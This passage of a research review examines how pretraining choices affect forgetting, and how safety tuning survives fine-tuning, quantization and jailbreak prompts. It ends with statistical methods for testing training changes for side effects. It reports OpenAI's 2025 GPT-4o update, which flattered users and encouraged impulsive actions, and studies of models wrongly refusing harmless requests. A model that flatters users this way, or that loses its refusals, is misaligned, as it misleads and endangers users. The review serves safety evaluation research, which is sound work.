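At 160 tokens per parameter, however, the same calculation gives about 0.75 points in favour of matching. Fine-tuning with Muon added 2.9 points to the model pretrained with Muon and nothing to the one pretrained with AdamW. This is larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs, but it is based on only one pretrained model per optimizer. The result suggests that matching may matter more after long pretraining.

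The word "ephemeral" in the title describes a disadvantage of switching optimizers that disappears when the learning rate is tuned, not one that fades as training continues. When the researchers continued pretraining on the original kind of text, matched optimizers had an advantage at one fixed learning rate, but not when each combination used its best learning rate. Some of the reported disadvantages of switching may therefore come from a poorly chosen learning rate. Matching still reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues had found, but it did not raise the benchmark scores.

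### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict most over Muon. The trend that Li and colleagues found implies that a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 160 tokens per parameter should be well past the point where AdamW overtakes Muon. But Zhao and colleagues found that using Muon throughout beat using AdamW throughout by 5.6 points at that scale. The difference in scale between the studies can't explain this, because the larger model and longer training should both have favoured AdamW.

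The studies measured different things. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 million tokens from a single dataset, and loss on old text made up half of their comparison. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on a broad mixture and reported how many questions the final model answered correctly. A model could forget more about general web text and still do better on those questions. A similar difference explains why results vary on which optimizer is better for fine-tuning Llama-2 7B, which was pretrained with AdamW. AdamW was better when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on mathematics and counted forgetting, but Muon scored higher, 41.2 against 38.2, when Zhao and colleagues used the broad mixture.

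Loss on old tasks can also rise without the model losing the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, split the probability of an old answer into two factors:

P(right answer) = P(right answer, given one of the old answers) × P(any of the old answers)

Suppose a model that classifies film reviews gives a positive review a 0.6 probability of "positive" and 0.3 of "negative". After it learns to sort news by topic, it gives the same review 0.08 and 0.02, and most of the remaining probability goes to topic words. The right answer has become much less likely, but its share of the two old answers' combined probability has risen from 67 to 80 percent. In 18 fine-tuning runs on small models, the total probability of the old answers always fell, but the models got better at choosing between them in 16. After three of the runs,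 the model got no answers right when any token was allowed, but 63 to 81 percent right when the researchers considered only the old answers. This forgetting would strongly affect a comparison of losses but might hardly affect a benchmark whose format the model had just practised.

Differences in tuning may also contribute. Li and colleagues tuned the learning rates for each size and budget, while Zhao and colleagues took their AdamW settings from an extensive earlier search and used the same main learning rate for Muon. The two studies also differed in their learning-rate schedules and in Muon's initial loss advantage, which was 0.064 nats in Zhao and colleagues' longer runs.

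One result from Zhao and colleagues supports the finding that models pretrained with Muon forget more. When they trained the longer-trained models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, accuracy on a standard test rose by about 3 to 4 points whichever optimizer was used in pretraining. Loss on pretraining text rose by 0.038 to 0.040 nats for the model pretrained with Muon, compared with 0.008 to 0.012 for the one pretrained with AdamW. These increases are small. Each run also used its own best learning rate, so the updates may have differed in size. Tracing the learning–forgetting frontiers of these models would show whether the two studies conflict.

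### Pretraining for later changes

If flatness reduces forgetting, developers can aim for it directly, for example with SAM, the optimizer that looks for weights where small shifts don't raise the loss much. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with SAM and AdamW on the same amount of text, then fine-tuned them on code until both had learned it equally well. The loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.5 nats for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model.

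SAM usually lowers pretraining loss more slowly than AdamW, so its models might forget less only because they are at an earlier stage of pretraining. To rule this out, the researchers compared models at equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still retained more. This is strong evidence that loss fails to measure something important for later training, although the models had at most 150 million parameters.

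Learning rates affect flatness too. Consider plain gradient descent near a minimum, on a single weight that is a distance x from its best value. With curvature h and learning rate η, one step changes the distance to:

new distance = (1 − ηh) × x

If the learning rate η times the curvature h is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. A learning rate of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200, and 0.001 allows up to 2,000. Lowering the rate near the end of training reduces the loss but also lets the model move into sharper regions. The exact limit is different for AdamW, but, as this suggests, Watts and colleagues found that higher peak learning rates gave better results after fine-tuning, even when the pretraining loss was slightly worse. Keeping the rate high for most of training and lowering it only near the end also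 worked better than lowering it gradually throughout.

Quantization also changes weights, by rounding them, so flatness should limit the damage there too. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, the loss rose less for models trained with SAM or with the late drop in learning rate. The benefit was greatest after long training, when quantization otherwise did the most harm.

SAM needs a second gradient at each step, so Watts and colleagues limit the extra computation by using SAM only in the final phase of training, while the learning rate falls. This combination did better than AdamW alone after fine-tuning and after quantization. In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) present a method for Muon that avoids the second gradient by reusing the previous step's gradient to decide which way to shift the weights. Training for 1,000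 steps then takes 1,001 gradient calculations instead of 2,000. They designed the method to reduce both forgetting and quantization damage, and tested it on small models such as Pythia-70M.

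## Retention of safety tuning

Safety tuning comes after pretraining and is often followed by other changes to the model. Companies fine-tune safety-tuned models for their own products, and other people compress them to run on cheaper hardware. A change to pretraining could therefore affect both how well a base model learns safe behaviour and how much of that behaviour survives later changes.

A model can do well on safety right after safety tuning and badly on retaining it through later training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to prefer safe answers, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. It measured the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer at each stage. The last column below shows the share of safe answers after ordinary fine-tuning divided by the share before it.

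| Model | Harmful answers after safety tuning | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Safe behaviour retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.06% | 75.4% | 25% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 48.5% | 56% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 86.8% | 39% |

Mistral learned safe behaviour almost perfectly during safety tuning but kept less of it than the other models after ordinary fine-tuning. Alpaca-7B's harmful answers rose by the fewest percentage points, but only because it had little safe behaviour to lose. Mistral would have ranked first in a test run straight after safety tuning, and Vicuna would have ranked first in a test run after the ordinary fine-tuning.

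### How researchers measure retention

Researchers usually test whether a model has kept its safety tuning by sending it harmful requests before and after a change and counting how many it refuses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score and be useless. Researchers therefore also count wrongful refusals, using harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Suppose fine-tuning raises refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 95 percent and refusals of harmless ones from 5 to 25 percent. The model has become worse at telling the two apart, although it would appear to have improved if only refusals of harmful requests were counted.

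An answer can be harmless even if it isn't a refusal. When Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use at a family dinner, one wrote a bland remark about the economy and the other a list of abuse. The benchmark counted both as failures, although a separate toxicity score was 0.04 out of 1 for the first answer and 0.90 for the second.

Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent. A five-point difference between two training recipes would therefore mean little if each were run only once.

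An average can hide changes in opposite directions, so *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tracks whether the response to each request flips from refusal to compliance. But flips can also be noise. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with 8-bit copies whose loss was almost identical. The automatic judge's label changed on 3 to 10 percent of requests, while the overall rate of harmful answers showed no clear change. The judge also missed many harmful replies, finding harm in 21 percent of one model's replies where human labels implied 38 percent.

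### What harmless fine-tuning does

The concern dates from 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-tuned models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and tested them with 330 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst possible harm score.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
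|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics made Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 substantially less safe, though training on harmful material did more damage. In *GR-SAP* (2026), training on mathematics weakened safety in every model tested. Mixing in safety examples generated by the model itself prevented much of the damage and usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than one percentage point.

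Medical fine-tuning has had mixed effects on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models was consistently safer than the general models it came from, while three other families were less safe. The damage can go beyond refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its parent on every safety-related measure, including its handling of contradictions and its demographic bias.

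The content of the new data seems to matter more than the act of retraining. Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with the model's own answers, and training on these weakened its safety tuning far less. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, unlike the open models, fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during fine-tuning.

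According to *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuned models still recognize harmful prompts but have become more compliant in general. Zhang and colleagues offer one reason why refusals are so easily lost. Safety tuning often teaches a model to refuse very different requests with the same stock sentence, and half of one Llama 3 model's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words. In their experiments, a small model learned a stock refusal as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. They suggest that the model treats the refusal as an isolated habit, with little connection to the meaning of the request.

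They then compared stock refusals with responses that explain why the particular request is harmful. They trained each base model on one kind or the other, then on 10,000 ordinary instructions.

| Base model | Safety examples | Harmful answers, before and after ordinary fine-tuning | Safe behaviour retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49% → 75% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanations | 29% → 59% | 58% |
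| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 24% → 87% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Explanations | 11% → 70% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | Stock refusals | 42% → 80% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | Explanations | 35% → 61% | 61% |

Training on explanations worked better than training on stock refusals at both stages, but part of the advantage comes from better learning rather than better retention. With Qwen, harmful answers rose by 30 points in the model trained on explanations and by 26 in the one trained on stock refusals, so by that measure the explanations were retained slightly worse.

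Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to retain safe responses better if the base model already gave them a high probability. The correlation was moderate within each setting, at 0.49 to 0.67, but only 0.28 when they pooled all the results. This suggests that a pretraining recipe that changes which responses are likely under the base model might also change how well the effect of a given set of safety examples lasts, even if the average loss stays the same.

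### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more direct link to pretraining. It treats a model as a program that compresses several datasets into a limited number of weights. Such a program saves the most bits by favouring the largest dataset. When new data arrives, its compression of the small datasets worsens more than its compression of the largest.

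Let |D₁| be the size of the pretraining data and |D₂| the much smaller size of the safety data. Ji and colleagues prove that when a little new data is added, the model's compression of each dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

rate for safety data / rate for pretraining data ∝ |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, to within a constant factor. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, because the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity. It implies that pretraining on more text, one of the most reliable ways to lower loss, makes safety tuning easier to undo.

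In their first experiment, the researchers tested whether a model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour more easily than away from it. They saved three copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and collected each copy's answers to new questions. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward) and earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For one pair of Llama 3 copies trained on safety data, it was 0.201 backward and 0.243 forward.

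This is weaker evidence than 27 out of 27 suggests. The two directions use different text, and loss depends on how predictable the text is. If a less trained copy writes more predictable answers, the loss would be lower going back even without any pull towards pretraining.

In the second experiment, models trained on more safe examples behaved better at first, but after a little training on examples of the opposite behaviour, they got worse faster and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the same framework to explain this, arguing that deeper alignment takes the model further from its stable pretrained state and so strengthens the pull back to that state. However, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that models tended to be safer after later fine-tuning if their safety dataset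 was larger. It also found that safety training didn't last as well when its examples resembled the later task, which dataset size can't explain.

Ji and colleagues repeated the second experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With larger models and more pretraining, the early decline was faster and the later decline slower. This fits the theory, but the TinyLlama copies come from successive points in one run, so they differ in loss and probably in learning rate as well as in the amount of data. The test therefore can't isolate the effect of the amount of data. Catastrophic overtraining, in which long pretraining makes weights more sensitive to change, would predict the same early decline without relying on compression.

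The theory also treats all the data as if the model compressed it together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, order matters a great deal. In *Hubble*, for example, models had forgotten passages that appeared only early in pretraining. The main limits Ji and colleagues themselves name are that their proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and that they haven't tested elasticity through all of pretraining and alignment.

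*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations researchers have given for why safety tuning is fragile, including that the tuning mostly affects the first few words of a reply, that it depends on a small share of the weights, and that later training moves the weights out of a "safe basin". These can all be partly true, but the pretraining recipe has an obvious role in only some of them.

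### How much depends on fine-tuning settings

Some of the safety loss from fine-tuning is avoidable. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and similar settings. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 16.0 percent of direct harmful requests with the standard settings and 4.6 percent with tuned ones. Its score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the model with tuned settings had not learned less. On Alpaca, tuning the settings cut harmful answers from 18.5 to 8.1 percent but slightly lowered the instruction-following score, from 4.98 to 4.67.

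Further tests after training on Dolly included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Settings | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Standard | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | Tuned | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Standard | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
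| Qwen2.5 3B | Tuned | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3 3B | Standard | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Phi-3 3B | Tuned | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% |

Safety tuning helped a lot with direct requests and much less with jailbreaks. Every model also did worse on harmless prompts, perhaps because it refused more of them.

Kim and colleagues avoided most of that cost by averaging the weights during fine-tuning:

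new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

With η = 0.25, Llama's rate of harmful answers to direct requests fell to 2.7 percent. It isn't obvious why this works so well, because the average stays close to the current weights and does little to hold the model near its starting point. The starting weights make up only a quarter of the average after one step and about a millionth after ten.

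*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) argues from theory that fine-tuning inherently involves some conflict between safety and new skills. If so, good settings could reduce the loss of safety but not eliminate it. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two defences which add safety data work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Anyone comparing how well two base models retain safety tuning therefore has to tune the learning rate for each, as when comparing forgetting.

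Kim and colleagues also added random noise to a safety-tuned model's weights. Safe behaviour disappeared at a noise level where general helpfulness had declined only slightly. If this holds widely, a model could lose its safety tuning while a test of its other abilities showed almost no decline.

### Quantization and pruning

Developers often check only that a compressed model's quality has held up. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough to show that safety has held up too, using 51 combinations of model and number format that covered six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 combinations that used two common 4-bit methods. Formats with 5 or more bits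 per weight changed refusals by less than 3 points, as scored by an automatic judge.

For every pair of measures tested, the link between quality and safety was positive for some models and negative for others. This may be partly because the quality measures scored text mostly by its similarity to reference answers. One 4-bit copy scored 8 points higher than the original model on such a measure, although rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model.

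Kaya used loss instead, and it was no better a guide to changes in safety behaviour. At 4 bits, the safety behaviour of two of his three models changed significantly, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful answers. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. In another 4-bit format, Qwen's loss rose almost twice as much, by 0.265 nats instead of 0.144, but its safety behaviour didn't change significantly.

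To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. These changed behaviour in both directions, and their average effect was near zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the error changed the effect roughly in proportion. At half the real error, Llama's loss had hardly changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

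The shift therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding rather than the amount. In terms of the earlier 50-round example, this looks more like random spread than a steady push in one direction. One 4-bit format shifted neither of these two models and changed refusals by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's study, so some formats may be safer. But Kaya tested only three small models, and his results give no rule for predicting which copies will change.

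Pruning could have similar effects, especially if safe behaviour depends on a small share of the weights. When Hooker and colleagues pruned image classifiers, accuracy fell in a few classes while the average barely changed. Pruning a language model could weaken its refusals in the same way, but this is an inference from image models.

### Safety behaviour in a few experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a developer add weights without adding much computation per token, so the design is attractive to anyone selecting changes by loss or speed. If harmful requests mostly went to the same few experts, safe behaviour might depend on those experts and on the router still sending such requests to them.

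*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared routing for harmful and harmless prompts. Apparent safety experts were harder to see in Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts for each token, than in OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64. The paper suggests that when a model has fewer, larger experts, each one has to do more varied work. But the contrast between the models depended on the system prompt. Without one, a measure of how widely the routing differences were spread was 3.15 for Mixtral and 2.80 for OLMoE. With one of the system prompts tested, it was 3.15 for both. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) also concludes that safety-related routing in Mixtral is spread out rather than controlled by a fixed set of experts.

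Switching to many small experts could therefore concentrate safe behaviour as a side effect. However, the models compared differ in many ways besides the number of experts, and a difference in routing doesn't show that later fine-tuning or compression would do more damage.

### Direct evidence and inference

No published experiment appears to vary a pretraining choice, match the models on loss, give them identical safety tuning and then measure how much of that tuning survives further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes close. It varied the pretraining text about AI, then gave all four versions of the model the same later training, including 150,000 safety examples. Versions pretrained on more positive text about AI remained better aligned than the baseline, so identical later training doesn't always erase differences between base models. But this result doesn't show how much of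 the safety tuning would survive another round of training.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) measures retention. It taught models to reflect on the safety of text, either only after pretraining or during pretraining as well. Both versions kept the behaviour under harmless fine-tuning. Under training meant to break the behaviour, models taught only after pretraining lost it quickly, while those also taught during pretraining were more robust. This suggests that pretraining can affect retention, at least when developers design it to. However, the change was made for safety, and the models' safety training was deliberately different. The safety task in Han and colleagues' weight-decay study measured learning, not retention.

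The direct evidence concerns changes made after safety tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens the safety tuning, and some quantized copies behave differently from their originals. The case that pretraining changes chosen by loss affect retention rests mostly on evidence about how models respond to later changes in general. Li and colleagues found that models pretrained with Muon tolerate less noise in their weights than models pretrained with AdamW. Watts and colleagues briefly trained an existing 1-billion-parameter model further with SAM, which reduced forgetting by 31 percent after mathematics training and by 40 percent after 4-bit quantization. If refusals are as sensitive to noise as Kim and colleagues found, differences like these could also affect safety.

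Lower loss on pretraining text could even go with worse retention of safety tuning. This loss measures how well a model keeps what pretraining taught it, but safety tuning teaches the model to depart from some of that behaviour. A base model that holds on to its pretraining more firmly might keep its safety tuning better because its weights tolerate change. It might instead lose that tuning sooner because it returns more readily to its old behaviour, as Ji and colleagues would predict.

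## How to test a change for side effects

A controlled experiment can show whether a training change has side effects. To test the switch from AdamW to Muon, for example, a developer would:

1. list the properties to check before training anything, with a measure for each and the smallest shift that would matter;
2. train models with each optimizer to the same loss;
3. repeat both kinds of run with several random seeds;
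4. give every model the same later training, including safety tuning;
5. measure the properties before and after the later training.

The list of measurements has to come first because some will always move by chance, and it is easy to explain those movements afterwards. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) define the effect of a change as the average outcome of training with it minus the average outcome without it. That effect is specific to one training recipe and model size, and the same change may act differently with another recipe or size.

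### Equal loss and equal later training

Suppose a developer trains one model with AdamW and another with Muon on the same budget. The AdamW model reaches a loss of 2.60 and reproduces 10 percent of a set of training passages, while the Muon model reaches a loss of 2.56 and reproduces 14 percent. The developer then trains longer with AdamW, until the loss is also 2.56, and that model reproduces 13 percent. About 3 points of the 4-point difference are therefore associated with the lower loss, and 1 point is specific to Muon. The comparison at equal budget is still useful because it shows what users would get if the developer switched to Muon.

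Matching the loss means training one model for longer, which can affect memorization and plasticity. One check is to match the loss twice, once by lengthening the AdamW run and once by shortening the Muon run. If both comparisons give a similar difference, training length probably isn't the cause. A shortened run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule, since stopping a long run halfway leaves the rate too high.

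Equal later training means the same data and the same amount of tuning for each model, with a separate search for each model's best learning rate. The comparison also needs several base models from each pretraining recipe. Five fine-tuned copies of one base model show how much the results of fine-tuning vary, but they test the pretraining recipe only once.

Models with similar loss can rank far apart when their answers are compared. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l*, Thomas, a hobbyist, fine-tuned 13 small models on the same instructions and had a language model rank their answers in four rounds. The model with the fourth-lowest loss came last in three rounds and tied for eleventh in the other. Another model, which had started from the same weights with the same settings but trained on different hardware, came between third and fifth, though its loss was only 0.04 nats lower. Thomas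 could not find the cause of the difference, and with only one run of each model, it may have been chance.

### Variation between training runs

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas revisits an earlier post's finding that clipping large gradients lowered a model's loss by 0.014 nats. Changing only the random seed lowered the loss by 0.018 in one run and 0.038 in another, so the apparent gain from clipping could easily have been luck.

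van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied this variation with ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed set the starting weights and the grouping of the training text. Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds in 48 of the 50 runs. The other two, both at the largest size, had sudden spikes in their loss and ended up clearly worse. A developer who happened to get one of them in a test with a single run per recipe would have blamed the recipe.

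Models with similar scores could still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training.

Other studies found more variation in benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations between seeds as high as 2 percentage points for 1-billion-parameter models.

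Testing one property may take more seeds than testing another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports on models trained on artificial sequences before ordinary text. With three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the effect on each category of downstream task had the same direction in every seed. Loss on retrieving text word for word fell by 0.033 nats on average but rose by 0.014 in one seed.

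A developer can get a rough idea of how noisy a benchmark is, without training any more models, by checking how much its score fluctuates between the last saved copies of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters and found that the benchmarks that fluctuated most in this way were also the ones whose scores varied most between seeds.

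### How many prompts and how many runs

Suppose a model correctly refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and the developer wants to detect a fall to 93 percent. If the two models answer separate sets of prompts, the number needed for each is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real fall of that size, to 80 percent. The result is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 prompts.

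| Fall to detect | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,100 |
| 50% to 48% | 9,800 |

Many safety tests are much smaller. Qi and colleagues used 330 prompts, which gives only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 93 percent.

Giving both models the same prompts helps, because only the prompts they handle differently matter. If the new model wrongly answers some prompts that the old one refused, making up 3 percent of all prompts, and refuses another 1 percent that the old one answered, about 780 prompts are enough to detect the difference. If the models' refusals agreed only as well as the answers in *PolyPythias*, with a kappa of 0.5, the test would need about 1,100.

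More prompts can't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose refusal rates have a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. A developer who trains one model per recipe, tests each on 2,200 prompts and allows only for the choice of prompts will find a "significant" difference between equally safe recipes about 40 percent of the time. Even with unlimited prompts, the number of runs needed for each recipe is roughly:

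k = 2 × 7.84 × (s/d)²

To detect a shift of 2 points, a developer needs about 4 runs of each recipe if the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, and about 16 if it is 2 points. The true numbers are slightly higher because the developer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. Few developers could afford 32 large training runs to test one change, so most can detect only big effects at full size.

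*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes how a team discovered that it had been comparing recipes as if training twice with the same one would give the same score. On a 1,000-question benchmark like the team's, the expected error from the choice of questions alone is about 3.4 points. Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds produced about twice as much variation, so some of the differences the team had reported were too small to distinguish from random variation.

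Testing many properties adds false alarms. If a change has no side effects and the developer tests 20 independent properties at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The developer can reduce the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent by testing each property at the 0.25 percent level, but the refusal test then needs about 4,200 prompts per model instead of 2,200. The developer may need fewer prompts overall if they run the ordinary tests first and repeat only those that raise an alarm, with new seeds and new prompts. The chance that any false alarm survives both rounds is also about 5 percent. However, if each round has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall, the chance that both detect it is only 64 percent.

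Finding no significant difference doesn't show that a change is harmless. If two models each refuse 95 percent of 2,200 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference still includes a fall of 1.3 percentage points, even before accounting for variation between random seeds.

### Separating changes that arrived together

The simplest way to find the source of a side effect in a recipe with several new components is to remove one accepted change at a time and retrain. If the side effect disappears and the loss stays low, the removed change wasn't needed for the improvement and the developer can drop it. If the side effect disappears but the loss rises, the change that lowered the loss probably also caused the side effect.

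This works badly when changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. A factorial design reveals interactions by testing combinations of changes, as in this invented example:

| Optimizer | Data | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 95.0% |
| New | Old | 94.5% |
| Old | New | 94.8% |
| New | New | 91.0% |

Each change does little harm alone, but together they cost 4 points. The interaction is:

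91.0 − 94.5 − 94.8 + 95.0 = −3.3 points

A developer who tested each change separately against the old recipe would expect a total fall of 0.7 points. A developer who removed each change separately from the new recipe would attribute falls of 3.8 and 3.5 points to them, which add up to more than the actual total. Removing one change at a time can also miss a side effect entirely. If either of two components is enough to make a model overconfident, the model stays overconfident when only one is removed.

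A full factorial design tests every combination of changes, so ten changes require 1,024 recipes, compared with 11 for removing them one at a time. A fractional design tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. For three changes, four recipes can be enough: one with all three changes and three with one change each. But such a small design can't distinguish the effect of one change from an interaction between the other two. If a new tokenizer appears harmful, the cause could instead be an interaction between the new optimizer and the new data.

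Interactions occur in real pretraining. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 on the web corpus DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM gave the better loss and benchmark scores at one learning rate, and the other version did at a slightly higher one. They explain such reversals by considering a single training step:

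change in validation loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation text, and b measures how much curvature along the step limits the drop in loss. If one dataset has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 2, the first lowers the loss more when η is 0.05, but the second lowers it more when η is 0.2. When both datasets are tested with the same settings, the choice of settings can therefore determine which one lowers the loss more.

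### OpenAI's sycophantic update

The best-documented case of a side effect passing a company's checks is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the update. The changes were in post-training, and OpenAI did not choose them by pretraining loss.

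In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it often tests small training adjustments separately and then combines them. The update it describes combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no factorial experiment testing the changes alone and in combination, so this interaction is plausible but unmeasured.

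The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

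OpenAI's tests didn't cover sycophancy, so running them on more prompts would not have helped. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress.

### Do small models predict large ones?

Because large training runs are expensive, most tests of side effects will use small models. The evidence that small models can predict the results of large ones comes mainly from choosing training data for its effect on benchmark scores. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora and checked, for each pair of corpora, whether the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. It did in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from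 guessing. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes were no more efficient.

Results on some tasks were much easier to predict than on others. Very small runs were enough to predict which corpus would do better on easy school science questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly useful until the researchers used partly trained copies of the large models.

Small models fail nearly every hard question, so their accuracy provides little information. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the right answer, in bits per byte. Comparing models with 150 million parameters then identified the better corpus for a mathematics test in 90 percent of pairs, up from 51 percent with accuracy, and for a programming test in 95 percent, up from 68. The average over all 30 tasks rose less, from 77 to 84 percent. The probability a small model assigns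 to a refusal may also be more informative than a count of refusals, though nobody in these studies tested that.

Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. But they ranked the datasets by loss. A very low rate could hide side effects that depend on the learning rate, such as sharpness and memorization, so it seems a poor choice for testing them.

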